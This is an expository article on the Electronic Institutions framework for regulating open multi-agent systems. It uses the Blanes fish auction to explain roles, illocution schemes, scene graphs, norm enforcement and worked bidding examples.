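# Electronic Institutions: specifying how software agents interact through roles, scenes and norms

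## What an Electronic Institution is and the problem it addresses

An Electronic Institution is a machine-readable set of rules for how independently built software agents interact, together with the software that enforces them. The rules specify which roles an agent can take (such as buyer or auctioneer), which messages it may send in that role and when, and what those messages oblige it to do. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) near Barcelona have developed the framework since 1997. Their first model, a fish auction, is the easiest example for understanding most of the ideas.

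### The auction house at Blanes

Noriega's *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1999) describes the fish market in Blanes, a port in Catalonia. In the 1990s, close to 70 boats landed their catch there and had to sell all of it through one hall run by the local fishermen's guild. People there had reasons to be wary of each other. Not long before, sellers had hidden poor fish under the best ones in their baskets, and buyers had answered with tricks of their own. A buyer might bid without the money to pay, or collude with an employee.

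The house removes much of the need for trust by fixing the procedure. An employee called the admitter weighs, grades and tags each box. The computer system sets a starting price, usually 20% above what that type of fish last fetched on an earlier market day. The auctioneer then starts a clock that counts down the price per kilogram. Each buyer carries an infrared device with a single button, and the first to press it buys at the price on the display. The winner takes as many boxes of the lot as they want, and the house auctions the rest again, starting at 1.2 times the sale price. If two buyers press at the same moment, the system declares a collision and restarts the lot at a price 20% higher. The house charges the winner's account at once and settles with the boats every two weeks, so a fisherman doesn't have to find out whether a particular restaurant owner pays debts.

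Noriega argues that this reliability is also profitable, because buyers who have learned to trust the admitter's grading will accept a high-quality label and offer the premium immediately.

### Agents whose code the designer cannot see

Noriega's project was to find out whether a similar house could run over the Internet with programs among the traders. In this literature, an agent is a program or person that takes part and makes its own decisions. Auctions suited the purpose because a bidder only has to press the button or wait, but the reasoning behind that choice can draw on supply, resale prices and guesses about rivals, under severe time pressure.

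Such a market is an open multi-agent system, one that agents written by different parties may enter and leave. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) describes the typical population as agents built by different people, in different programming languages, to represent different parties and pursue individual goals. According to *Modeling Agent Institutions* (Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues), it is not known in advance which agents will join an institution or when they will leave. Their goals are also unknown, and the institution has no control over how they decide and cannot rely on them to comply with its conventions.

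These difficulties hardly arise in a closed system, where one team writes every component and can correct any that misbehaves. The operator of an open market cannot do this and, on Noriega's account, should not want to, because an operator that also wrote the traders' programs would have a conflict of interest. Traders also prefer to keep their independence in tools and knowledge, and the operator prefers to keep foreign code off its own machines. Noriega's solution generalises the buyer's button. The market operator supplies each agent with a component called a governor, through which all the agent's messages pass, and leaves the agent's internals alone. The operator can then test and certify the governors without reading the traders' code.

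### North's rules of the game

Electronic Institutions take the word "institution" from economics. The economic historian Douglass North described institutions as the rules of the game in a society, meaning the formal or informal constraints that people devise to shape their dealings with one another. D'Inverno and colleagues summarize these constraints as covering what individuals may and may not do, under what conditions, and what sanctions they face if they break the rules. They give Robert's Rules of Order, the manual of parliamentary procedure, as an example. Noriega read North at the suggestion of a colleague, Néstor Duch Gary, at a time when, by Noriega's own admission, the thesis was reinventing the wheel.

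North distinguished institutions from organisations, so in his terms the conventions of the Blanes auction are the institution and the guild that runs the hall is an organisation. Fornara and colleagues note that other theorists, including Herbert Simon, count the organisation itself as the institution, and that computer scientists tend to use one name for both the specification and the running system. The Electronic Institutions framework does this deliberately. In *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2004) assign an Electronic Institution two jobs: making the conventions explicit to participants and guaranteeing that participants comply. A written specification is enough for the first job, but guaranteeing compliance requires working software.

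Noriega, in *Fencing the Open Fields* (2006), compares an institution to a fenced plot in an open field. Conditions outside the fence may be confused and unpredictable, but inside it participants deal with each other on equal terms. Maintaining those terms takes a good deal of routine administration. The institution has to publish its conventions and keep them stable, so that a trader who returns next month does not have to start again. It also has to check who enters, make sure participants honour their commitments, and establish who is to blame when they do not.

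The framework grew through a series of doctoral theses. Noriega (1997) submitted the first, on the fish market, to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. Noriega's earlier work on the design of Compranet, the Mexican government's online procurement system, had helped to turn the project towards auctions, and the group chose Blanes because the institute had once had its premises there. By 1999, in *Auctions and Multi-agent Systems*, Noriega and Sierra were applying the same ideas to institutions other than auction houses. The institute published Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar's 2001 thesis as *On the Design and Construction of Agent-mediated Electronic Institutions* (2002). In the foreword, the thesis supervisors write that the work gave the concepts a clear operational semantics (an exact account of what happens at each step of a run) and produced the infrastructure to run them. Marc Esteva's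 thesis followed in 2003, and by 2004 the group had a suite of tools for designing, simulating and running institutions.

Interest has revived with language models. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites Electronic Institutions as a precedent for system-level rules and points to recent work that applies ideas about institutions to groups of language-model agents.

### Four working assumptions

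Arcos and colleagues assume that participants are agents that persist over time, can be identified, can communicate and can adopt commitments. Whether an agent is a person or a program makes no difference. Identity matters because a market cannot keep an account for a trader, or expel one, if it cannot distinguish that trader from others.

Interactions are also repetitive. The house sells every lot of fish the same way, so it is worth writing the procedure down once and letting traders concentrate on the price.

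The other two assumptions are that every interaction is a speech act, the philosophers' term for an utterance that does something, such as a promise or a request, and that only the utterances of participating agents can change the environment they share. The framework calls these utterances illocutions. Physical actions enter the institution only through messages that represent them, and d'Inverno and colleagues use correspondence chess to show that this need not be much of a limitation. The players have no common board. They send each other moves by post or email, and each message changes the state of the game exactly as moving a piece would. At an electronic auction, the auctioneer's declaration that a box is sold triggers the transfer of money from the buyer's bank. Linking words to effects in this way requires what Noriega calls constitutive rules, which define what a message counts as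 in the outside world.

Arcos and colleagues call the assumptions "rather innocent", but grant that a purely conversational picture makes some parts of the framework artificial, notably the passages between conversations. The assumption about shared state has more serious consequences than they acknowledge. If only utterances inside the institution count, the institution cannot regulate what participants arrange elsewhere. The Blanes hall did not restrict mobile phones, and Noriega deliberately leaves coalitions between buyers out of his model of the market, as something that happens outside it. Two buyers who agree by telephone not to bid against each other break no rule of the model, yet they can lower the price a fisherman gets. *Institutional AI* (2026) aims to use institutional means to govern a related kind of collusion, among language-model agents in a simulated market.

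### A restricted kind of openness

Arcos and colleagues limit the framework to what they call "a-open" systems, rather than open systems in general. In an a-open system, autonomous, independent entities are willing to conform to a common and explicit set of conventions. Anyone may build an agent, by any method and for any purpose, and the agent may come and go, but it cannot take part if it refuses the conventions. In MASFIT, a later system for remote bidding at several fish markets, the equivalent condition was that buyers would have to sign a contract and provide guarantees before taking part.

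An agent that accepts an institution's rules on entry may still break them. A trader can sign the contract and then bid beyond its means, through malice or a programming error, which is why Fornara and colleagues include possible non-compliance in their definition of openness. The institution needs a way to deal with agents that try to break rules they have accepted.

### Preventing a violation or punishing it

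*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, by Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, treats regimentation and enforcement as two ways of making an institution's norms affect its agents. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible. Under enforcement, the action remains possible, but the institution watches for it and imposes a sanction on any agent that breaks the rule.

Blanes used both, and Noriega makes much the same distinction in describing the market, between "structural" and "discretional" rules. The handling of collisions is regimented. The electronic system applies the 20% increase to everyone, and buyers cannot avoid it by appealing to the auctioneer. Credit works in a similar way. A buyer with a limit of 500,000 pesetas who has spent 450,000 can still buy lots worth up to 50,000. Once the credit runs out, the system disables the button.

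Other rules depend on people. Sellers must put fish of different quality into separate lots, but they have an incentive to cheat because a few poor fish hidden in a good lot sell at the good price. The admitter may catch the mixture when tagging the boxes. If not, the auctioneer can split the lot before bidding starts, or the buyer can return it afterwards and the house auctions it again. The later the mixture is caught, the more of the market's time it wastes and the more it damages the seller's reputation and price. A determined cheat can still get past all these checks. Sellers could also avoid a 2% commission and 14% tax by selling fish outside the hall. This was against the rules, but Blanes had no enforcement mechanism of its own and relied on the tax authorities.

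Noriega's credit example shows that regimenting every rule software can regiment can cost the seller money. The buyer whose button has just stopped working may be the one willing to pay most for the lot, and the auction house exists to get fishermen a good price. So the auctioneer could, on request, have the staff check the buyer's credit history, extend the limit and auction the lot again by voice. The idealised software version, which Noriega named the Fishmarket, removes most of this discretion but handles credit by sanction. The institution checks a winning bidder's funds after the bid, fines a bidder who cannot pay, and expels one who cannot pay the fine.

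Regimentation also has a limit. A governor can block a message that an agent should not send, but blocking does not help when the agent fails to send a message it owes. Noriega has the governor take a default action when the deadline for such a message passes. This keeps the process moving, but it means the governor acts in the agent's place.

How far an institution should constrain its agents remains in dispute, including among the framework's creators. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, including Noriega and Sierra, object that existing implementations mostly constrain behaviour and therefore severely limit the agents' autonomy. Fornara and colleagues say the answer depends on the application, since an electronic market may need full regimentation while a system for resolving conflicts may not. That seems right for the cases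 above. Simultaneous bids have a known list of outcomes, so little is lost by hard-wiring them, but assessing the quality of a box of squid takes judgement.

### From rules to a specification

A programmer could also write an auction in a coordination language, a formal language for stating the order and conditions of exchanges between concurrent programs. These languages offer lower-level operations such as sending, waiting and choosing, and a designer who wants obligations or fines usually has to build them from these.

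An Electronic Institution organizes agents' interactions through roles, scenes and norms. Every agent enters under a role, such as buyer or seller, which determines its rights and duties regardless of who programmed it. Agents converse in scenes, each of which handles one kind of business, such as admission, bidding or settlement, and specifies which role may say what at each point. The scenes form a network, and an agent's role determines which routes it may take between them. For example, a buyer must pass through admission before it can bid. Norms connect what agents say in one scene with what they must say in another, so a buyer who wins a lot in the bidding scene must send a payment message in the settlement scene.

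## Roles and the messages agents may send

A bidding program and an auctioneer program can trade only if they use the same terms for fish, boxes and prices. Different people wrote the two programs, so they may represent data quite differently internally. The designer of an Electronic Institution defines the shared terms in the dialogical framework, the part of the specification that fixes the vocabulary, the types of message and the roles. Inside the institution, agents can send only the messages this framework allows.

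Arcos and colleagues define the dialogical framework as a tuple, or ordered list, of six elements:

`DF = ⟨O, L, I, R_I, R_E, R_S⟩`

The right-hand column below fills them in for the simplified fish market that d'Inverno and colleagues use as their worked example.

| Symbol | Element | In the fish market |
|---|---|---|
| O | Ontology: the vocabulary of the domain | box number, type of fish, weight, price, seller |
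| L | Content language: how terms combine into statements | a relation followed by its terms, as in bid(box17, 15) |
| I | Illocutionary particles: the types of message | inform, commit |
| R_I | Internal roles, for the institution's staff | auctioneer, seller-administrator, buyer-administrator, accountant, supervisor |
| R_E | External roles, for outside participants | buyer, seller |
| R_S | Relationships between roles | an auctioneer may not also be a buyer |

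Arcos and colleagues define the ontology as every entity that an admissible message or a norm refers to. Messages and norms therefore cannot refer to anything the designer leaves out. The fish market's vocabulary has a term for the weight of a box of fish but none for freshness, so a buyer cannot complain within the institution that the fish is old.

The terms also have to be consistent. D'Inverno and colleagues list the participants in their auction as "auctioneer" and "buyer", but call the second role "bidder" in their message patterns. A human reader hardly notices, but a program that compares role names would treat "buyer" and "bidder" as two roles.

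### The form of an illocution

Arcos and colleagues write an illocution as ι(speaker, hearer, φ, t), where ι is the particle, φ the content and t the time. D'Inverno and colleagues add the roles in which the speaker and hearer are acting. With those included, an offer and a bid might look like this:

`inform(Bob: auctioneer, all: buyer, offer(box17, cod, 12, 15), 36487)`

`commit(Alice: buyer, Bob: auctioneer, bid(box17, 15), 36487)`

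In the first, Bob, acting as auctioneer, informs all the buyers that box 17, which holds 12 kilograms of cod, is on offer at 15 euros. In the second, Alice, acting as a buyer, commits to Bob to buy it at that price.

The hearer named in the formula determines which agents receive the message. According to Fornara and colleagues, an agent perceives only illocutions that include it among the intended listeners, so every buyer receives Bob's offer but only Bob receives Alice's bid.

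The time stamp on a message settles disputes about order, such as whether a bid came before a rival's or before the auctioneer closed the round. D'Inverno and colleagues count time in whole seconds, which is too coarse for their example, where the auctioneer may lower the price after 200 milliseconds of silence. Several successive prices could carry the same stamp, so a working market would need smaller units.

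Fornara and colleagues point out that particles in this framework have no social semantics, meaning that no general rule defines what obligations a speaker takes on by using one. The software treats "commit" only as a label to match. If the designer replaced it with "inform" in the pattern for bids, and the bidding programs made the same change, the auction would run exactly as before. Alice becomes liable for the price because of the consequences that the designer attaches to a winning bid elsewhere in the specification.

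No designer can write Alice's bid in advance, because nobody knows at that stage that Alice will join or which boxes will come up for sale. The designer does know which role will be speaking to which, and with what particle. The specification therefore contains illocution schemes, which are message patterns with variables. The scheme for a bid is roughly:

`commit(?x: buyer, !y: auctioneer, bid(!box, !price), ?t)`

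A question mark shows that a place in the message is still open, and an exclamation mark shows that an earlier message has filled it. The auctioneer's offer fixes the auctioneer, the box and the price, so only the bidder and the time of the bid remain open. The buyers at Blanes have the same choice when they decide whether to press the button.

### Payments and other physical acts

Alice can bid by sending a message, but to pay for the fish she has to move money. Only messages can change the institution's records, so a bank transfer that no agent reports has no effect on them. Designers therefore represent the transfer by a message. Fornara and colleagues give the example of the term "pay", which stands for a real movement of funds made in a way the parties have agreed on, just as "exhibit A" in a trial stands for an object available in the courtroom. In the worked auction example, the auctioneer's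 message declaring a sale reduces the winner's recorded credit by the price of the box.

Sending the message does not guarantee that the money moves. Fornara and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no axioms connecting institutional facts with physical ones, and that designers connect the two ad hoc for each application. Noriega calls this work grounding and divides it into two tasks: giving the institution legal standing, which may come from a contract, a charter or a law, and making its terms correspond reliably to things in the world.

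The second task can be expensive. In MASFIT, the remote-bidding system, the market must pay the seller for every item sold, even if the buyer defaults and the record shows a completed sale with the money missing. The market then draws on a credit line or escrow that each buyer must set up when signing the contract. The technology supplier commits to a level of service and to penalties for malfunctions, and may insure against those penalties. Buyers and supplier therefore bear costs before any fish are sold. Since these precautions lie outside the specification, a designer could check every role and message and still not notice that one of the precautions was missing.

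The Mexican government could change the law to match its software, which a fish market cannot do. Once Compranet, its procurement system, was running, the government rewrote the public purchasing regulations to describe what the software did. It still had to audit whether suppliers carried out their contracts.

In an earlier article, Fornara and co-authors objected that most proposals for electronic institutions had concentrated on norms and neglected two other parts of social reality, a socially defined ontology and linguistic conventions. The objection is only partly fair to the dialogical framework described here, which has an ontology that every message must use. But the framework does not specify what the words count as outside the institution, and it gives "commit" and "inform" no meaning of their own.

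### Why rules attach to roles

Electronic institutions attach rules to roles rather than to named agents, so the rules work in a market whose traders the designer has never met and don't have to change whenever somebody joins. One agent can also buy at one point and sell at another under the rules that fit each activity. Arcos and colleagues add that the rules should be fair, meaning that all agents that adopt a role should have the same rights, duties and opportunities. In MASFIT this had to hold between programs and people as well, so a remote buying agent receives the same information and the same chances to bid as a buyer standing in the hall.

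In the model of d'Inverno and colleagues, an agent joins an institution as a "guest". It keeps this role until it has stated which roles it wants and the institution has checked its credentials.

A role can also carry attributes, which the institution may read and change. Every buyer has a credit balance, and the auctioneer has a fee percentage and a running total of fees earned. Attributes let a general rule take account of individual circumstances. For example, a bid counts only if the bidder's credit covers the price. This rule applies to every buyer, but each has their own balance, so buyers with equal rights can have very unequal means, as in the hall at Blanes.

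### Staff and outsiders

Internal roles correspond to the jobs of employees and are held by staff agents. Arcos and colleagues never allow an external agent to take one, because the institution delegates its own services and duties to these roles. The buyer-administrator registers buyers, the auctioneer declares who has won, and the accountant settles the bills. If an outside trader's program could act as auctioneer, it could ignore a rival's bid, let the price fall, and declare the box sold to the trader, using only messages an auctioneer may send. The operator cannot inspect an outsider's code for such cheating, but it writes the staff agents itself and has to complete them before opening the institution to anyone else.

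Staff may also need information that traders should not have. Fornara and colleagues mention traders' credit accounts and the list of agents that have violated a convention, which designers can show to internal agents but not to external ones. In an auction with a falling price, a buyer who knew that every rival was nearly out of credit could safely wait for the price to drop further.

The division between internal and external roles is static, so an outsider cannot earn a staff role through good conduct. It also depends only on the roles agents play, not on who built them. In MASFIT, the company that enforces the market's conventions also offers buyers ready-made bidding agents. Noriega concedes that this blurs the border between the independent market-maker and the buyer, though buyers would find such agents hard to develop themselves. The arrangement is formally valid because the bidding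 agents act as buyers, which makes them external, and the specification has no place to record who supplied them.

### Incompatible roles and authority

Some abuses are possible only when an agent can take two roles. For example, a seller who can also bid in an ascending auction can push up the price of its own goods. *Designing Institutional Multi-Agent Systems* (Sierra, Thangarajah and colleagues) describes two relationships between roles that a designer can use against such abuses. Dynamic separation of duties prevents an agent from holding both roles at the same time, so an agent that is selling cannot bid, though it may become a buyer later. Static separation of duties is stricter and prevents an agent from holding both roles within the institution even at different times.

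An institution for booking flights and hotels illustrates static separation. A staff role called the reliability monitor keeps information about the companies that provide these services, and an agent with this role may never act as a travel agent or a customer. A travel agent with access to the monitor's role could improve its own record or damage a competitor's. Letting it hold the two roles only at different times would not prevent this, because the altered record would remain after it switched back to being a travel agent.

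D'Inverno and colleagues apply static separation to the auctioneer and the buyer, but explain it as a ban on holding both roles simultaneously, which Sierra and colleagues call dynamic separation. The difference matters in a fish market, where the auctioneer has to know each seller's reserve price, below which a box of fish will not be sold. Under dynamic separation, an agent could learn the reserve prices as auctioneer, give up that role, and then bid as a buyer, knowing how far each price can fall. Static separation prevents this. It also supplements the division between staff and outsiders, which keeps traders out of staff jobs but does not by itself keep staff agents from trading.

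However, both rules apply to individual agents, and one person may own several. MASFIT lets each human buyer run any number of buying agents, and its staff agents track the combined commitments of each buyer's agents. A market would need similar records of who owns which agents to stop one owner from selling through one agent and bidding through another.

Other relationships rank roles. D'Inverno and colleagues give the example of a committee, in which the chair may take on any member's responsibilities but an ordinary member cannot perform the chair's actions. In their fish market, a supervisor decides when the market opens and closes, and the auctioneer and other staff cannot leave for the exit until the supervisor decides to close. If an auctioneer could end the session alone, it might do so as soon as a favoured buyer had enough fish, leaving the remaining boats' catch unsold.

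A designer has to do more than declare such authority. D'Inverno and colleagues formally define a relationship as a set of pairs of roles, and require only that both roles appear on the institution's list, so writing "authority" next to supervisor and auctioneer does not change how the market runs. The supervisor's power comes from the condition that stops the staff from reaching the exit.

### What a role leaves open

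D'Inverno and colleagues sum up a role as "what can be said and to whom". It contains no goals and no procedure for making decisions. The buyer's role specifies the form of a bid and when one is allowed, but not what a box of squid is worth or whether to wait for a lower price. Software can therefore generate only the skeleton of an agent from a specification, as Arcos and colleagues note, and a programmer has to supply the decision-making. Noriega describes a MASFIT buying agent as free to choose the parameters of the messages the rules allow, and considers that "quite enough for an auction market".

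An institution's specification has no direct place for the designer's own goals. Sierra and colleagues therefore combine the framework with Prometheus, a general method for designing agent systems that includes recording goals. One goal for the travel institution was that service providers should be reliable, but the team found that no norm or constraint in the specification could express this. They suggested adding a conversation in which customers can complain, and banning any provider that receives too many complaints. This turns the goal into messages that agents in a certain role may send, which the institution can handle. The institution could then detect an unreliable hotel only if a customer reported it, and would need a further procedure to tell honest complaints from false ones.

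## Scenes: conversations specified as graphs of permitted messages

A scene specifies one kind of group conversation as a graph. The nodes are states of the conversation, and each edge is a message, or a period of silence, that takes the conversation from one state to another. Agents may send only the messages on edges that leave the current state. The graph is needed because the dialogical framework lists the messages that agents in each role may send, but not the order in which they may send them. With that list alone, a buyer could bid for a box that nobody had offered, or an auctioneer could declare a sale before the first bid.

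Arcos and colleagues take the word "scene" from the theatre. Each group of agents that goes through a scene produces its own scene execution, as a company of actors performs a written play. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues describe a scene execution by its current state, the participating agents and their roles, and the values that the agents' messages have fixed so far.

### The parts of a scene

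Arcos and colleagues define a scene as a tuple:

`s = ⟨R, DF_S, W, w0, W_f, (WA_r), (WE_r), Θ, λ, min, Max⟩`

The right-hand column below gives each element for an auction with rising prices. The auctioneer calls a price, buyers ask to buy at that price, and the auctioneer keeps raising it until nobody asks. The example is adapted from *Interaction Model Language* (Joseph, Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues, 2006), a deliverable of the European research project OpenKnowledge.

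| Symbol | Element | In the rising-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| R | Roles that take part | auctioneer, buyer |
| DF_S | The part of the dialogical framework that the scene uses | inform and request, with contents such as offer, bid and sold |
| W | States | w0 to w6 |
| w0 | Initial state | w0, before the auction opens |
| W_f | Final states | w2, after it closes |
| WA_r | States in which role r may enter | auctioneer: w0; buyer: w0 and w1 |
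| WE_r | States in which role r may leave | w2 for both roles |
| Θ | Edges, each an ordered pair of states | eight, such as (w4, w5) |
| λ | The label on each edge: a message scheme with any constraints, or a timeout | on (w4, w5), a buyer's bid |
| min, Max | Fewest and most agents in each role | auctioneer: 1 and 1; buyer: 1 and 15 |

Entry and exit states differ by role because agents in different roles join and leave at different points. Here a buyer may join in w1, between two lots, but not during the bidding. The definition requires at least one exit state for every role, though an agent may have to wait to reach it. In this auction buyers can leave only in w2, so a buyer that has all the fish it needs after the first lot must stay for the remaining lots. A designer could let buyers leave in w1 as well, but would then have to decide what happens when the last buyer leaves.

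Because agents arrive one at a time, no scene can have its minimum number of agents from the start. Joseph and colleagues treat the minimum as a condition for starting, so whichever agent is managing the scene lets others in but holds back the conversation until enough have arrived. D'Inverno and colleagues require the limits to hold throughout. They also require an empty scene to be closed, yet define a new scene as both open and empty. Read strictly, these rules prevent any scene from beginning, a problem that Joseph and colleagues' reading avoids.

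### How messages fill in the context

Most edges carry an illocution scheme, the kind of message pattern used earlier for Alice's bid. Joseph and colleagues give exact rules for its two kinds of variable. A free variable, such as ?price, matches any value of the right type, and the match adds that value to the execution's list under the name "price". A bound variable, such as !price, matches only the value most recently recorded under that name, so a message with any other value is inadmissible.

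This list of recorded values is the scene's context. If the auctioneer calls 10 euros and later 11, both stay on the list, but !price now means 11. The context lets a small graph handle any number of prices. Without it, the designer would need one state for a good on offer at 10 euros, another for 11, and so on.

Edges can also carry constraints, which compare the values in a new message with those on record. D'Inverno and colleagues give the example of an auction in which each bid must exceed the highest so far by at least 5 euros:

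`?bid ≥ !highestbid + 5`

Here ?bid is the amount in the message under examination and !highestbid is the amount on record.

D'Inverno and colleagues also set out how the software should check a message. On every edge leaving the current state, it replaces the bound variables with their latest values, then looks for the single scheme that the message fits. It records the new values and tests the constraints on the matching edge. If they hold, the scene moves to the next state and the software makes any updates attached to the edge, such as reducing a buyer's credit. If they fail, the software removes the new values, leaves the state unchanged and returns an error.

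Choosing an edge before testing its constraints causes trouble in the fish auction example, where prices fall. Two edges for a bid leave the bidding state. One is for buyers with enough credit and leads to the declaration of a winner, while the other is for buyers without it and leads back to the bidding. Both have the same message pattern, so the procedure cannot choose between them without checking the buyer's credit. Testing the constraints while choosing the edge would solve this.

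The scene needs an edge for buyers without credit if the market is to fine them for bidding beyond their means. The designer could leave such bids inadmissible, but an inadmissible message adds nothing to the context, so there would be no record of the bid.

A misplaced constraint can block a scene even when the graph is sound. In the same auction, the message that declares a sale is constrained to prices at or below the seller's reserve price. D'Inverno and colleagues elsewhere describe this as the condition for withdrawing a box, so it seems to be on the wrong edge. As printed, a buyer who bids above the reserve takes the scene to a state where the auctioneer cannot declare the sale or do anything else.

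The remaining kind of label is a timeout, which moves the scene on when no agent has sent a permitted message for a set period. It protects the institution from agents that fall silent. In Esteva and colleagues' model, a timeout changes only the scene's state. D'Inverno and colleagues also let it update values, which their auction uses to lower the price after each silence. The length of a timeout can be a recorded value, so an auctioneer can allow more time for one lot than another.

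### An auction with rising prices

Joseph and colleagues write the buyer's message in their auction as follows:

`request((?y Buyer)(!x Auctioneer)(bid !good !price))`

As in the pattern for Alice's bid, only the bidder is left open, so a buyer cannot name its own price.

Their account of the scene contradicts itself in places. The formal tuple lets buyers enter in w0 or w1, but the prose lets them enter only in w0. The tuple allows 1 to 15 buyers, while the prose allows 0 to 100. The list of edges has no route from a bid back to further bidding, although the program code does. The version here uses the tuple's entry states and buyer limits, and adds the missing edge.

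The adaptation also changes how the scene records prices. In the original, each new price the auctioneer calls replaces the old one, stored as "price", and the auctioneer later declares the good sold at the latest recorded price. If a buyer accepted 11 euros and nobody responded to 12, the good would sell at 12. The adapted scene therefore records the accepted bid and the bidder separately. It clears both at the start of each round so that a lot with no bids can't go to the previous lot's winner. Joseph and colleagues' code leaves the conditions for selling and withdrawing a good as unfilled placeholders. In the adapted scene, these conditions depend on whether a bid is recorded.

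| No. | Edge | Speaker | Message or event | Condition or update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w0 → w1 | auctioneer ?x | startauction(?a) | loads the list of goods |
| 2 | w1 → w3 | auctioneer !x | startround(?good, ?price, ?time) | takes the next good; clears y and bid |
| 3 | w3 → w4 | auctioneer !x | offer(!good, !price) | |
| 4 | w4 → w5 | buyer ?y | bid(!good, ?bid) | ?bid = !price |
| 5 | w5 → w4 | auctioneer !x | offer(!good, ?price) | ?price > !price |
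| – | w4 → w6 | nobody | timeout after !time seconds | |
| 8 | w6 → w1 | auctioneer !x | sold(!good, !bid, !y) | there is a bid on record |
| 9 | w6 → w1 | auctioneer !x | withdrawn(!good) | there is no bid on record |
| 10 | w1 → w2 | auctioneer !x | close | no goods are left |

The message numbers follow the original, which skips 6 and 7. The auctioneer addresses every message to all buyers, and buyers address their bids to the auctioneer. Messages 8 and 9 share an edge. Strictly, the tuple gives each pair of states a single label, but Joseph and colleagues also use edges that carry several alternative messages.

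In an invented example, Bob is the auctioneer, Alice and Dan are the buyers, and box 17 starts at 10 euros with five seconds for bids.

| Event | State afterwards | Values recorded or changed | Permitted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, Alice and Dan enter | w0 | none | Bob may open the auction |
| Bob sends startauction(a1) | w1 | x = Bob, a = a1 | Bob may start a round |
| Bob sends startround(box17, 10, 5) | w3 | good = box17, price = 10, time = 5; y and bid empty | Bob may offer box 17 at 10 |
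| Bob sends offer(box17, 10) | w4 | none | either buyer may bid 10; five seconds of silence end the bidding |
| Alice sends bid(box17, 10) | w5 | y = Alice, bid = 10 | Bob may offer box 17 at any price above 10 |
| Bob sends offer(box17, 11) | w4 | price = 11 | either buyer may bid 11; silence ends the bidding |
| Dan sends bid(box17, 11) | w5 | y = Dan, bid = 11 | Bob may offer box 17 at any price above 11 |
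| Bob sends offer(box17, 12) | w4 | price = 12 | either buyer may bid 12; silence ends the bidding |
| Five seconds pass | w6 | none | Bob may declare box 17 sold to Dan at 11 |
| Bob sends sold(box17, 11, Dan) | w1 | none | Bob may start another round, or close if no goods are left |

Suppose that, just after Bob calls 12, Alice bids the earlier price by sending bid(box17, 10). Her message fits the scheme because the scene is in w4, where buyers may bid, and she has named the right box. The constraint then compares her bid of 10 with the recorded price of 12 and fails, so the scene stays in w4 and Dan's bid of 11 stays on record. In the model of d'Inverno and colleagues, the clock measures the time since the last successful message, so Alice cannot keep the bidding open by sending bids that fail.

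If Alice instead sends bid(box17, 12) after six seconds, the price is right but the scene has already moved to w6. The edges leaving w6 carry only messages from Bob, so her bid matches none of them. A bid she sent in time would also fail if it reached the software after the timeout, because the software checks a message against the scene's state at the moment it examines the message.

### What the graph does well

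D'Inverno and colleagues chose finite graphs because most engineers are comfortable with them and because a graph specifies what agents may say without prescribing what they do. For example, Alice may bid in state w4, but she is not required to.

Auctions suit this form because they consist of short, repeated rounds with clear turns. The loop between w4 and w5 allows any number of bids in a round. A designer can also see from the graph who may speak at each point, and notice what the rules leave out. For example, the graph allows Dan to accept 12 euros when the bid on record is already his own. Adding the constraint ?y ≠ !y to message 4 would prevent this.

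The graph also shows that w5 has no timeout. If Bob's program crashes just after a bid, the auction stops, and the buyers cannot leave because their only exit is w2. Adding a timeout to w5 would not be enough, since every later route to w2 needs a message from the auctioneer. The designer would have to add a separate way to abandon the auction, or rely on the institution to replace its own staff agent.

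### Simultaneous bids

A scene changes state as soon as it receives an admissible message, so it has no natural way to represent a tie. If Alice and Dan both accept 10 euros at the same instant, the software must examine one message first. That bid moves the scene to w5, and the other becomes inadmissible. When prices are rising, the order usually matters little, because the loser can accept the next price. But if neither would pay more than 10 euros, the order decides who wins the sale.

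In a falling-price auction, the first bid always wins the box, so a buyer with a faster connection has a lasting advantage. D'Inverno and colleagues describe a fish market that, like the one at Blanes, restarts the bidding after a collision. Their worked scene leaves out the restart and assumes that no two buyers bid at the same price.

A designer can restore the rule by having the scene collect bids before the auctioneer declares a result. The first bid would lead to a waiting state and set a counter to one, and each further bid would loop back to that state and add one to the counter. After a short timeout, the auctioneer could declare a sale if the counter is still one and a collision if it is higher. The designer would also have to decide whether each extra bid restarts the timeout, and prevent a buyer from forcing a collision by bidding twice.

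That last condition is awkward to write with bound variables, because !y gives only the latest bidder. But the framework does not prescribe a constraint language, so a designer may choose a richer one. Vasconcelos proposes a version of electronic institutions that combines first-order logic with set theory to represent protocols with many agents. Set notation is well suited to conditions on everyone who has bid.

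### Messages that may come in any order

Graphs grow quickly when several messages must all arrive but their order does not matter. Suppose a sale becomes final once the seller, the buyer's bank and a carrier have each confirmed it. The graph needs a separate state for every combination of confirmations received so far, so this one step takes eight states and twelve edges. With ten confirmations, it would take 1,024 states and 5,120 edges.

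Here too the designer can track progress in the context instead of the graph. A single state with a loop for each confirmation is enough if the scene records which confirmations have arrived and a constraint checks that all of them have. This makes the graph compact, but it no longer shows what the parties are waiting for, so readers have to study the constraints to find out whether the sale can be completed. Coordination languages often have an operator for running parts of a protocol in parallel, but Joseph and colleagues never use theirs when they translate a scene, because only one agent speaks at a time in a scene.

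### One state for everybody

All agents in a scene execution share a single current state. Joseph and colleagues call this the scene's fundamental integrity constraint and give an example of what can go wrong without it. Agents a and b are each permitted to send a message, and the two messages lead to different states. If a sends its message first and b is not notified, b will try to send a message that is no longer valid. A third agent, c, may be entitled to send the next message but be unable to detect this, because a's message was not addressed to c.

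The same difficulty arises in the rising-price auction. Since only Bob receives Alice's bid, Dan may accept the same price a moment later, and his message fails even though, as far as he knows, the bidding is still open. The institution therefore has to tell agents when the state changes, as well as deliver their messages. Joseph and colleagues distinguish a total version of this requirement, in which every agent always knows the current state, from a partial one, in which an agent needs to know it only when it wants to send a message. The partial version requires fewer messages, but it hardly suits a buyer who has to decide within seconds whether to bid.

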